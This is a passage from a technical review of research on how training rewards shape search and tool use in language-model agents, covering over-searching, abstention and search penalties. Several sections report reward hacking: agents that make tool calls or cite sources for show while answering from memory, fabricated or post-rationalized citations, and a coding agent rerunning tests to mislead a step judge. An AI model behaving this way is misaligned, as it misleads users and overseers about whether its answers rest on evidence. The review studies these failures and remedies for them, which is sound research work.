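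Search results seem to strongly affect whether models abstain. Models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every relevant passage appeared to support some answer, but on 89% to 99% when every relevant passage indicated that there was no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated this, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because people mostly write down what they know, not what nobody knows. The contrast may overstate the effect of the passages, since models are also more likely to recognise a question's flaw on their own if it is widely discussed.

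### What more searching buys

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit in steps from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy across both kinds of question rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with a limit of three, then hardly changed. TPC rose from 722 to 9,120. The TPC values in this experiment are several times those for the same model in the main comparison, and Xie and colleagues don't explain why, so the levelling off is more trustworthy than the TPC values.

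They also estimated how many searches each correct response had needed, by cutting the model's searches back one at a time and looking for the smallest number that still gave a correct response. Six models had made 0.620 searches per question on average when 0.364 would have been enough. That is an excess of 70.5%, or about one unnecessary search for every four questions. This standard is strict because it relies on hindsight. A model that has found the right answer may reasonably check it, and it can't predict that the check will be redundant.

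The evidence that reasoning makes over-searching worse is weaker. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its answer accuracy from 74.1% to 74.6% and lowered its abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%. With about 600 questions of each kind, that is roughly three more correct answers and seven fewer abstentions. TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, but it includes reasoning tokens, so it would have risen even if the model had searched no more.

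OpenAI's deep-research version of o4-mini had the highest answer accuracy and the lowest abstention rate of the three OpenAI systems compared. It used 38,900 tokens per correct response, about 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search. That is a good reason not to send short factual questions to such a system, but it doesn't show whether the extra tokens are justified for the long research tasks the system was built for.

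Poor search results also raise TPC. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages stripped of Wikipedia's text, TPC rose 3.6-fold across six models, while answer accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. Live web search gave the best answer accuracy, 72.3%, but the worst abstention, 46.5%.

Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect how a model handles later ones. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that always ended with the same test question. After a series of answerable questions, the model became less likely to abstain when it should. After a series of unanswerable ones, its abstention held steady or improved slightly. TPC rose with the length of the conversation in every case, though part of the increase may come from processing a longer history.

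### Telling the model that it may decline

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies that need no training. Three changed the model's instructions or procedure. The fourth supplemented the search collection with ten artificial documents per question, which stated that the question had no answer. The table gives averages for six models with search.

| Change | Answer accuracy | Correct abstention | Tokens per correct response |
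|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Say that declining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| First judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents to the search collection | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Simply telling the models that they could decline raised abstention by 10 points and cut the cost by about a quarter, with a loss of 1.5 points on answerable questions. Without search, the same six models had abstained correctly on about 52% of unanswerable questions, so the instruction raised abstention by far more than search had lowered it. Xie and colleagues conclude that none of these remedies gives models the ability to search rationally, and the models did still answer more than a third of the questions they should have declined. But much of the problem seems to be that models don't treat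 declining as a success unless told to.

Training on right answers could easily teach this. If every training question has an answer, declining always earns 0, while a guess sometimes earns 1. A model trained this way should keep searching until it finds something to say. This link is an inference, because Xie and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary their training.

### More recent commercial models

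Commercial models differ widely in how well they adjust their tool use to a problem's difficulty. On GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 ran code 0.10 times per easy problem and 0.20 times per hard one, while Gemini 3 ran it 0.86 and 0.88 times. Gemini 3's accuracy on the easy problems was 98.0% without the tool and 86.5% with it. Some of that drop is an artefact, because the easy problems were those a model got right in at least half of its attempts without the tool, and the 98.0% comes from the same attempts.

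OpenAI has treated excessive tool use partly as a matter of instructions. Its coding tips for GPT-5 describe the model as thorough by default and advise developers to control its eagerness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's longer GPT-5 guide reported that prompts written for earlier models made the new model call tools too often, and that it made better choices once developers toned down their demands for thoroughness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) describes the next version as using far fewer tokens on easy inputs, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that it makes fewer tool calls.

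The test by Wu and colleagues suggests that the later GPT-5.5 searches for the wrong ordinary questions, rather than for too many of them. It does search a lot on very hard questions. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing on Korean subjects that allowed ten searches per question, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.09 searches when it answered correctly and 9.21 when it didn't. This doesn't show that the extra searches did harm, since harder questions lead to both more searching and more failure. They may not have helped much either. Doubling the limit to 20 lowered the accuracy of one open model, Gemma-4-31B, by 1 point and raised that of another by 4. A reward based only on the final answer would give a model no reason to give up sooner, because a wrong answer scores 0 whether it took two searches or ten.

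### When the same reward reduces tool calls

Rewarding only the answer doesn't always increase tool use. *OpenThinkIMG* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that learned to read charts with tools that could, for example, enlarge part of a chart or extract its text. The model first learned to imitate 1,471 examples of tool use, mixed with as many examples of reasoning in text alone. It then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no penalty for tool calls. Over the first 250 to 300 steps, its calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12, while its written responses grew from about 66 tokens to more than 80. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 59.4%.

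A likely explanation for this is that many of the calls the model had learned to imitate were making its answers worse. Su and colleagues instead see it as the model learning to use tools efficiently, which is less likely because a reward based only on the answer can't favour efficiency for its own sake. An outcome reward discourages a call when p₁ is lower than p₀ and encourages it when p₁ is higher, so the effect of training depends on where the model starts. A model that has just learned to imitate tool use may make many bad calls that training can remove, whereas one that rarely uses a helpful tool would mostly gain good calls.

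Some models search too little. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) found that small models tended to answer from memory when they should have looked things up. After being trained to search consistently, a small model made between 2.47 and 2.84 searches per question, up from 1.72. On HotpotQA, a trained model with 1.7 billion parameters matched one with 8 billion. When a tenth of the search results failed, it lost about 2 points of accuracy, while models without this training lost 12.

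Trained models also do not necessarily use all the searches they are allowed. *Search-E1* (2026) raised the limit to eight searches for models trained with a limit of four. Two of them still finished within three searches in about 80% of attempts and went past four in only 6% or 7%. The higher limit changed accuracy on multi-step questions by less than 0.2 points.

### How the answer is scored

How a reward scores the answer affects how much a model searches. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on questions that combine two to four facts. They compared exact matching with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words, and with a version of F1 that also gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. They trained the model three times with each reward, using different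 random seeds.

The exact-match reward did worst in all three comparisons, even though the test counted only exact matches. After up to 180 training steps, its models averaged 27.1% on seven sets of questions, compared with 30.5% for F1 and 30.7% for F1 with the format reward. The untrained model scored 9.2%. If the three rewards were equivalent, exact matching would still come last in all three comparisons one time in 27, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. At one seed, the exact-match model also caught up considerably when training continued to step 310.

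The exact-match models failed mostly because they didn't finish. On the multi-step questions, 22.8% of their attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for the F1 models and 5.0% for the F1 models with the format reward. Among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match models were slightly more accurate than the others.

The group-relative advantage may explain this. Suppose that in a group of five attempts, four run out of room without answering and the fifth answers "McComb" when the reference is "McComb, Mississippi". Under exact matching, all five score 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under F1, the fifth attempt scores 0.67 and the others 0, which gives the fifth an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5, so the model learns to stop and answer. Jayadas and colleagues propose the same mechanism, but they couldn't test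 it directly because they did not record how much rewards varied within groups.

In the longest runs, the F1 model's tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, while the exact-match model ended at 6.2. None of the rewards penalized tool calls directly. But the software cut off any attempt at 8,192 tokens, and attempts that reached this limit nearly always scored 0 because they ended without an answer. The limit therefore penalized searching indirectly. This effect was weaker under exact matching, where a partly right answer also scored 0.

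Xu and colleagues got the opposite result with larger models. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.2% after training with exact matching and 39.1% after training with F1, because the F1 model at times stopped answering. They call this answer avoidance and attribute it to missing and wrong answers both scoring 0. That can't be the whole explanation, since both score 0 under exact matching too. Jayadas and colleagues did not see answer avoidance when they trained a much smaller model with plain F1, and they regard its cause as an open question.

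Xu and colleagues prevented this failure by deducting 0.1 from any attempt that gave no answer and another 0.1 from any that made no search, which raised the F1 model's score to 42.9%. The first deduction addresses the failure directly. The second is a form of event reward, and it rewards searching even when the model already knows the answer, because a right answer from memory scores 0.1 less than the same answer after a search.

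## Tool calls made for show, and rewards for using the results

A deduction for not searching, like the one Xu and colleagues added, gets a model to search but not to read the results. For the question about the singer behind the fragrance Curious, a model that has memorized the answer can write a well-formed query, receive three passages, ignore them and answer "McComb, Mississippi". It scores the same as a model that found the answer in the passages.

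Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They define it as a form of reward hacking in which a policy earns high rewards by meeting the format requirements for tool calls and answering correctly, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. The usual reward for a search agent leaves room for this:

R = λ·R_format + (1 − λ)·R_answer

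Here λ is the weight given to format, and neither term takes the search results into account. If the model answers from memory, the search is merely wasted when the answer is right, but it makes a wrong answer look checked.

It is harder to notice that a model has ignored a tool's result with search than with code. If a program returns 391 for 17 × 23 and the model writes 381, the mismatch is easy to see. A search returns several passages in which perhaps one sentence matters, and the model has to interpret that sentence and combine it with other facts. If the answer agrees with a passage, the model may have used the passage or its memory, and the text looks the same either way. For this reason, Ma and colleagues study only tools that retrieve information.

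### Two signs of tool-call hacking

One sign is that the model falls back on a few tools whatever the question. Ma and colleagues measure this with the entropy of its tool use:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. H is 0 if every call goes to one tool and 1 if the calls are spread evenly. Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher, an agent with a web search engine and a browser for reading pages, and gave it a third tool that looks up facts in a knowledge graph. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. If the other 2.2% went to the knowledge graph, H was about 0.22. The extra tool also seems to have hurt, since accuracy fell on five of seven sets of questions.

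Low entropy is weak evidence of tool-call hacking, though. A model that always searches the web may read the results carefully and have little use for the other tools. High entropy doesn't rule out hacking either, because a model could spread its calls evenly and ignore the results. The formula is undefined for an agent with one tool, because log 1 is 0.

The other, more direct sign is that the answer stays the same when someone changes the evidence. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher then planned its next check as though it had found the information. Ma and colleagues describe this as typical but don't report how often it happened.

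Whether a model should keep its answer depends on how the evidence was changed. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tests separately whether an agent keeps its answer when the evidence is paraphrased and whether it changes its answer or declines to answer when an edit removes the support. Its agent passed 92.21% of the paraphrase tests. In one example where an edit removed the support, the evidence named a museum's founder but no longer gave her birthplace, and the agent said that the birthplace was missing.

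Keeping the same answer after a search can be reasonable. A model that remembers McComb might search only to check. It has good reason to keep its answer if the passages are blank, but it should reconsider if they all name another town. Contradictory results can therefore distinguish a model that checks from one that searches for show, while blank results can't. But a model can also trust its tools too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) studies that danger by rewriting search results to assert a wrong answer, so an agent fails if it follows them.

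### How Proof-of-Use rewards the use of evidence

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, that makes the model declare which tool results it used and then tests the declaration. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples written by GPT-5 to teach it this procedure before reinforcement learning.

1. The software gives every piece of returned evidence a unique identifier.
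2. After each tool call, the model has to begin its reasoning with a verdict, yes or no, on whether the results were helpful. If it says yes, it must cite the identifiers of the evidence it found useful.
3. Each of these declarations earns +1 if it is well formed, consistent and cites only identifiers that exist, and −1 otherwise. The citation reward is the average over the rollout, or 0 if the model made no tool call.
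4. The software picks one validly declared step and alters its evidence. If the verdict was yes, it replaces the cited text with something unrelated. If the verdict was no, it replaces one result with an invented passage that looks relevant. It then measures how the probability of a "yes" verdict changes.
5. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. An answer given without a tool call gets 0.
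6. The model also receives a score for whether the answer is correct, and this counts for more as training goes on.

For step 4, let q be the probability of "yes" with the real evidence and q′ the probability with the changed evidence. The reward is q − q′ if the verdict was yes and q′ − q if it was no. For example, if the verdict was yes and removing the evidence lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the reward is 0.02.

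The answer reward in steps 5 and 6 is

R_a = α·R_support + (1 − α)·R_correct

The weight α starts high and falls as the model's average correctness rises, passing 0.5 when that average reaches a set threshold. Early in training, the model earns no reward for correctness on most questions, so the support score gives it something to learn from. The total reward is the average of the citation reward, the altered-evidence reward and R_a, or −1 if the rollout's basic format is invalid.

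These rules strongly favour searching, even when the model can answer correctly without it. The table assumes that a rollout with a search earns the full citation reward and 0.5 for responding to altered evidence, and that a rollout without a search earns neither reward.

| Rollout | Total when α = 0.5 | Total when α is near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, right answer with full support | 0.83 | 0.83 |
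| Searches, wrong answer with full support | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Right answer from memory, no search | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Proof-of-Use gives a wrong answer with a well-cited source a higher reward than a right answer from memory, even late in training. It therefore doesn't discourage needless searches and probably encourages them. That may be acceptable for a research agent whose users want sources for everything, but a general assistant would also need a penalty for searching.

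The altered-evidence reward also tests only the model's verdict on whether the passages are relevant, so a model could learn to judge relevance accurately and still answer from memory. When the verdict was no, the reward is higher the more readily the model accepts an invented passage, which could make it more likely to accept false information.

### What the method achieved

Ma and colleagues tested the model on 3,197 questions from seven sets, only two of which had supplied its training questions. Averaged over the seven sets, a model judge marked 67.4% of its answers correct, compared with 60.2% for the DeepResearcher retrained with the same tools and 61.8% for the original DeepResearcher with two tools. A version trained only to imitate the GPT-5 examples, without reinforcement learning, averaged 41.9%.

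Ma and colleagues' model leads the retrained DeepResearcher by 7.2 points when a model judge scores the answers, but by 4.6 points on F1, which measures word overlap. An older system still had higher F1 scores than their model on three of the seven sets. Ma and colleagues also used a model judge to score answers during training, which may have raised their model's judged scores more than its F1 scores.

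The model performed well with unfamiliar tools. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 45.6% with a specialist search tool it had never used in training, and 43.9% when it also had a tool that was useless for the task. Adding the same useless tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score from 38.9% to 31.8%.

Ma and colleagues also varied the rewards. Training without the support score was very unstable and often collapsed. With a fixed mix of support and correctness, the model learned more slowly and had a lower final score than with the gradual shift. Altering the evidence at two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the result, which is some evidence that this part of the reward helps.

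Most of these results measure accuracy, so they don't show how much tool-call hacking remains. When the search result was replaced with "content", the trained model marked it unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool, but this is another example reported without a rate. A direct test would alter the evidence for a large sample of questions and count how often each model's final answer changed.

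### Citations can be for show too

Requiring identifiers that exist at least prevents the model from inventing sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested 12 open models on 900 questions. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but not in the raw models. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also trained a scorer that used only surface features of the citations. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A reward that ignores whether sources exist could therefore encourage fabrication, but Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training and concedes that the models may have been following the instruction to cite.

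A model can also cite a real source for show. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source also helped to produce it. If a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

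Researchers tested for post-rationalized citations by copying words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that statement and running the question again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they added nothing. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the sources.

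The model switched its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had found rates of up to 57%, but they used a different model and counted only answers that repeated the copied words. In the Joker case, the four added words do not say whom Ledger plays, so they are a poor reason to cite the altered passage, though one could argue that the model is right to cite a passage that now contains the statement's words.

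Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents trained from this model, including a version of Jin and colleagues' Search-R1. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. Every model received the same five passages and could not search, so the agents may behave differently when they choose their own queries. Still, a reward for right answers gives a model no reason to cite the passage it used, so it's unsurprising that the habit survived training.

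Khan and Bhuyan suggest running this test during training and penalizing a model whose citation follows the copied words, which would discourage citation by word matching. Neither this penalty nor the citation and support rewards in Proof-of-Use would catch a model that answers from memory and then picks the passage that actually supports the answer.

### Judging the reasoning instead

Another approach is to have a judge read the model's reasoning after each search and decide whether it uses the passages. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for several search agents. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the reasoning of a Search-R1 model used the evidence 68.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a version trained with an additional reward for correct format. After receiving passages, this version often just repeated that it needed to find the answer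 and searched again, until it reached its limit.

The version with the format reward answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the other version's 48.0%. A similar model trained without search answered 29.7% correctly. The version with the format reward must therefore have used the passages for many of its answers without writing anything about them, even though it appeared to be searching for show. A judge who reads the reasoning can tell whether the model discusses its evidence, but testing whether the answer depends on that evidence requires changing the evidence.

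Xu, Wu and colleagues then added the judge's verdict to the training reward, using a smaller model trained to imitate the judge. The new reward had a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a right answer. On average across seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning that used the evidence rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. They introduced the new reward only after the first pass through the training questions. When they applied it from the start, the share of reasoning that used the evidence rose to 76.6%, but accuracy reached only 43.3%. They interpret this as the model learning to hack the new reward. The same small model helped to train the agent and later graded it, so some of the gain in the use of evidence may also come from the agent writing in a way that this grader scores highly.

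Their schedule is the reverse of the one in Proof-of-Use, which first rewards support for the answer and gradually shifts towards rewarding correctness. Both papers found that a gradual change worked better than a constant reward. The right order may depend on the model's starting point, since Ma and colleagues had already taught their model the procedure from examples and Xu, Wu and colleagues had not.

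### Rewarding a search for finding the answer

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that is easier to check. Its method, DeSA, trains in two stages. In the first, a rollout earns 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the model's final answer. In the second, a rollout earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the reference. A rollout that searched for the town's railway history would earn 0 in the first stage unless a retrieved passage also named McComb, Mississippi.

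DeSA reduced the share of rollouts with no search, a repeated query or an invalid query from 23.4% to 7.0% in a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with training on exact matches alone. The searches found the answer for 64.5% of questions, up from 59.5%, and average accuracy across seven datasets rose from 33.6% to 36.3%. Combining the two rewards in a single stage gave an average accuracy of 35.0%. Penalizing bad searches in the first stage reduced these failures further but lowered final accuracy to 34.7%, apparently because the model also became worse at finding answers.

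The first stage can easily go on too long. The model's accuracy peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, although its searches kept getting better at finding the answer. Nothing in that stage rewards the model for reading what it finds. Models that switched to the second stage later took much longer to recover, so Wang and colleagues recommend switching just before accuracy drops.

DeSA thus trains a model to find evidence, and relies on the outcome reward to train it to use that evidence. When Xu, Wu and colleagues judged the 7-billion-parameter DeSA model, its reasoning used the passages only 25.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 16.0% on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was close to that of Search-R1 on both, so it too may use the passages more than its written reasoning shows. Like Proof-of-Use, DeSA's first stage rewards the model for looking up things it already knows.

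### Running a test again to persuade a judge

Coding agents can also make tool calls for show, especially when a judge scores the steps as well as the result. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train agents to fix software. The agent first writes a plan, and each stage of the plan has conditions that the work must meet. Programs check some of these conditions and a language model judges the rest. If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix a fault and test the result, an agent can just run the same test several times and mislead the judge into approving the stage. The test's output is visible, but the judge has to decide whether rerunning the test served any purpose.

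Their remedy is a separate score for each step that can be 0 or −1 but never positive. Simple programs assign it under six rules, which penalize:

- running the same command a third time in a row;
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause;
- commands that only print fixed text;
- scripts that only print fixed text;
- steps before the last one that take no action;
- running a command again within a stage when nothing has changed in between.

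These rules don't give an agent a new reward to exploit, because it earns nothing by satisfying them. The citation reward in Proof-of-Use can be exploited, because a well-formed declaration earns +1 even if the declaration had nothing to do with the answer.

Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without the penalties. The version trained with them solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. The version trained without them solved 49.4%, made 18.7% more tool calls and repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training. Many of its printed messages and repeated commands contributed little. Wang and colleagues saw almost none of this in the version trained with the penalties, but they were looking for the same patterns that the rules penalize. An agent that varied its command slightly each time might escape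 both the penalties and their check.

The judge also has more influence than its small weight suggests. To limit hacking, Wang and colleagues give the judged stages little weight and count them only on problems that the agent solves in none of its attempts or in at least 75% of them. But on some of these problems every attempt has the same outcome, and dividing by the spread in rewards then magnifies any small difference between them. If every attempt fails, an approved stage scores −0.8 and a rejected one −1.2, and the only training signals are the judge's verdicts and the penalties. A penalized step in an approved stage then scores −1, but the other steps in that stage keep their −0.8. The agent therefore still gains from the judge's approval, even when it loses credit for the repeated test that earned it.

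## Charging for tool calls, and the opposite failure

The step penalties that Wang, Friedland and colleagues gave their coding agent apply to commands that almost never help. It is harder to decide which searches to penalize, because the same search can be essential for one question and useless for the next. Designers who want fewer searches usually lower the reward slightly when the model searches and let it learn which ones are worthwhile. If the penalty is too large or starts too early in training, the model may develop tool avoidance and stop making calls that would have improved its answers.

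### What a discount does to the decision

The simplest charge is a discount on right answers that used a search. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, applied one to a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can search the web by image or by text. Their reward is

R = 0.9 · A · s + 0.1 · F

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The factor s is 1 if the model didn't search and lower if it did. Wu and colleagues give the penalty factor as 0.1, which could mean that a right answer with a search keeps 10% of its value or that it loses 10%. Losing 10% fits their results much better. The trained model still made about two thirds of the searches available to it, which it would hardly have done if searching wiped out nine tenths of the reward.

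Suppose that a search would raise the chance of a right answer from p₀ = 0.75 to p₁ = 0.80. After a 10% discount, searching is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the model does better by answering directly, and it loses 5 points of accuracy. With a discount of d, the model should search only if

(1 − d)p₁ > p₀

In this example, the search would have to raise accuracy by more than 8 points to increase the model's reward. If the actual drawbacks of a search amount to more than 0.05 on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, the model is right to skip it. If they amount to only 0.02, the discount has made the model too reluctant to search.

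A percentage discount has the advantage of discouraging search less on hard questions. When p₁ is 0.80, the search has to gain 8 points, but when p₁ is 0.20, it has to gain only 2. However, the discount doesn't adjust for the stakes. If a designer makes a right answer about a drug dose worth ten times as much as one about a film, both sides of the inequality grow tenfold, and the model is no more likely to search for the dose. With a fixed deduction per search, the larger reward would make the model more likely to search.

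The discount reduced searching. Without it, the model soon used nearly all the searches it was allowed and earned only a slightly higher reward. With it, the model used 67.1% of its allowance of two searches per question, averaged over five sets of questions. It used 88.5% on questions about recent news images and 42.5% on SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions that it could more often answer unaided, so it was adjusting to the question to some extent. It answered 54.6% of all questions correctly, compared with 51.6% for the same model without this training when it always ran both searches. This 3-point lead is weak evidence for the discount because reinforcement learning also taught the model to write better queries and make better use of the results.

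The choice of training questions mattered as much as the discount. Wu and colleagues used about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that didn't. When they kept the discount but dropped this balance, the model again searched almost every time. If every right answer to a question used a search, the discount lowers all their rewards by the same proportion, and the group-relative advantage cancels that change when it divides by the spread of the rewards. A discount can therefore teach the model to search less only on questions it sometimes gets right without searching.

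### A reward that shrinks with each call

The discount in *MMSearch-R1* is the same for one search as for two, so a second search is free. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, propose a method, OTC-PO, in which the reward keeps falling as the calls add up. In the version for PPO, a rollout with m tool calls earns

R = A · cos(πm / (2m + c))

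where c controls how fast the reward falls. Wang and colleagues set c to the maximum number of calls, which was four in their search experiments.

The version for GRPO compares m with n, the fewest calls in any right answer the model has so far given to the same question. If n is 0, the formula is the one above. Otherwise it simplifies to

R = A · sin(πm / (m + n))

The table shows what a right answer earns.

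| Calls made | PPO version, or GRPO version with n = 0 | GRPO version with n = 1 | GRPO version with n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The GRPO version doesn't penalize the first search on a question that seems to need one, which improves on a flat discount. But n depends partly on luck, because Wang and colleagues keep the lowest value seen throughout training. A single correct guess from memory sets n to 0 permanently, and every later correct answer to that question that uses one search loses 13% of its reward.

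Multiplying by A means that a wrong answer earns 0 however few calls the model makes. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards, and found that the model could then score higher by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. When every attempt at a question is wrong, a subtracted charge discourages the model from searching on a question it can't yet answer. This effect is as outsized as that of a small bonus, but in the opposite direction. If the charge multiplies the reward instead, all the attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

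This protection weakens if the reward also gives credit for correct format, because a correctly formatted wrong answer then gets a higher reward when the model makes fewer calls. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable, since calls that end in a wrong answer are wasted. That is true in hindsight, but a model still learning to search has to make some calls that fail.

Wang and colleagues also argue that their reward doesn't sacrifice accuracy. They adapt an earlier proof about shorter reasoning, which concerns an ideal policy that answers every question correctly. For such a policy, the reward can only favor the correct solution with the fewest tool calls. Real models get some answers wrong, and for them the reward can favor a less accurate choice. With the PPO version, a search that raises accuracy from p₀ = 0.70 to p₁ = 0.80 earns an expected reward of only 0.69, so the model gets more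 reward by not searching, even though it gives up 10 points of accuracy.

### How much accuracy OTC-PO costs

OTC-PO had its best result with a 7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. When trained with PPO and rewarded only for correct answers, the model made 3.28 searches per question. With OTC-PO it made 1.04, a reduction of 68.3%, and its accuracy barely changed (44.6%, down from 44.9%). On HotpotQA, searches fell from 3.74 to 1.46 and accuracy was again about the same.

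A 3-billion-parameter model lost 4.8 points on Natural Questions and 1.9 on HotpotQA with the PPO version. The abstract of the conference version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, accordingly describes accuracy as comparable "especially for the larger models".

Chen, Zong and colleagues, whose own method appears below, tested OTC-PO at Tencent and found that models trained with it searched less but scored lower than models trained with Search-R1, which rewards only the answer. On four sets of multi-step questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 41.27% with 2.06 searches per question after OTC-PO, and 45.40% with 3.16 searches after Search-R1. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.72% with 1.56 searches after OTC-PO, and 43.19% with 3.77 after Search-R1.

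The two papers agree on questions that usually need a single fact. Chen, Zong and colleagues also found no real loss there, with OTC-PO scoring within 0.1 points of Search-R1 for both models. The papers disagree about multi-step questions, and much of that disagreement may come from the models that OTC-PO was compared with. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only for right answers scored 38.0% on HotpotQA despite making nearly four searches per question. The corresponding model at Tencent scored 46.6%. The first model seems to have gained little from many of its searches, so a penalty could remove them without lowering its accuracy, while the Tencent model had more accuracy to lose.

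Wang and colleagues also changed the instructions in their search experiments, telling the model to make every search count, so some of the reduction in searching may come from the instructions instead of the reward. Chen, Zong and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so their result also calls for some caution.

Overall, OTC-PO seems to remove searches with little loss of accuracy when one search is enough, but to lower accuracy by a few points when the answer depends on a chain of several facts. The results for models that run code are loosely consistent with this. On two years of problems from the AIME competition, OTC-PO cut tool calls by between 41% and 67%. Accuracy stayed the same in one of the four comparisons and fell by 3.3 points in the other three, which is a single problem because each year's AIME has only 30.

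A simpler explanation for the loss on multi-step questions, which Chen, Zong and colleagues call reward hacking, is that the reward penalizes searching too heavily and the model responds by searching less. Per 100 questions, the Qwen3 model trained with Search-R1 made 110 more searches than the one trained with OTC-PO and got about 4 more answers right, or roughly 27 searches for each additional right answer. At $5 per thousand searches, the price Xie and colleagues used, each additional right answer costs about 13 cents. The extra tokens add to that cost and users wait longer, but plenty of them would think a right answer worth it.

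### Why tool productivity is a poor target

Wang and colleagues introduced tool productivity, defined as right answers divided by tool calls. Their best case was Natural Questions, where tool productivity rose from 0.136 to 0.429.

Tool productivity is useful as a description but flawed as a target, because a model can increase it by giving up on any question that needs more searches than average. It is also undefined for a model that never searches, since the formula divides by zero. The numerator counts right answers from memory the same as right answers after a search, so a model that avoids searching will look very efficient on a test with many easy questions.

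The results from Chen, Zong and colleagues for the Qwen3 model on multi-step questions show how misleading it can be. The last three rows are versions of their method, AKBE.

| Training | Accuracy | Searches per question | Right answers per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (Search-R1) | 45.40% | 3.16 | 14.3 |
| OTC-PO | 41.27% | 2.06 | 20.0 |
| AKBE | 46.82% | 2.60 | 18.0 |
| AKBE with examples from a fixed model | 45.84% | 2.45 | 18.7 |
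| AKBE without examples that need a search | 43.56% | 2.15 | 20.3 |

The two least accurate models have the highest tool productivity. A company choosing between these models by that measure would pick one that gets over 3 more questions wrong per 100 than AKBE. Reporting accuracy and the number of calls separately is more informative.

### Paying a bonus for the fewest searches

Instead of charging for extra searches, a designer can pay a bonus to the attempts that did without them. Song and colleagues took this approach in R1-Searcher++, the successor to R1-Searcher. A right answer earns 1, and the right answers that used the fewest searches earn an additional

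min(2σ², η)

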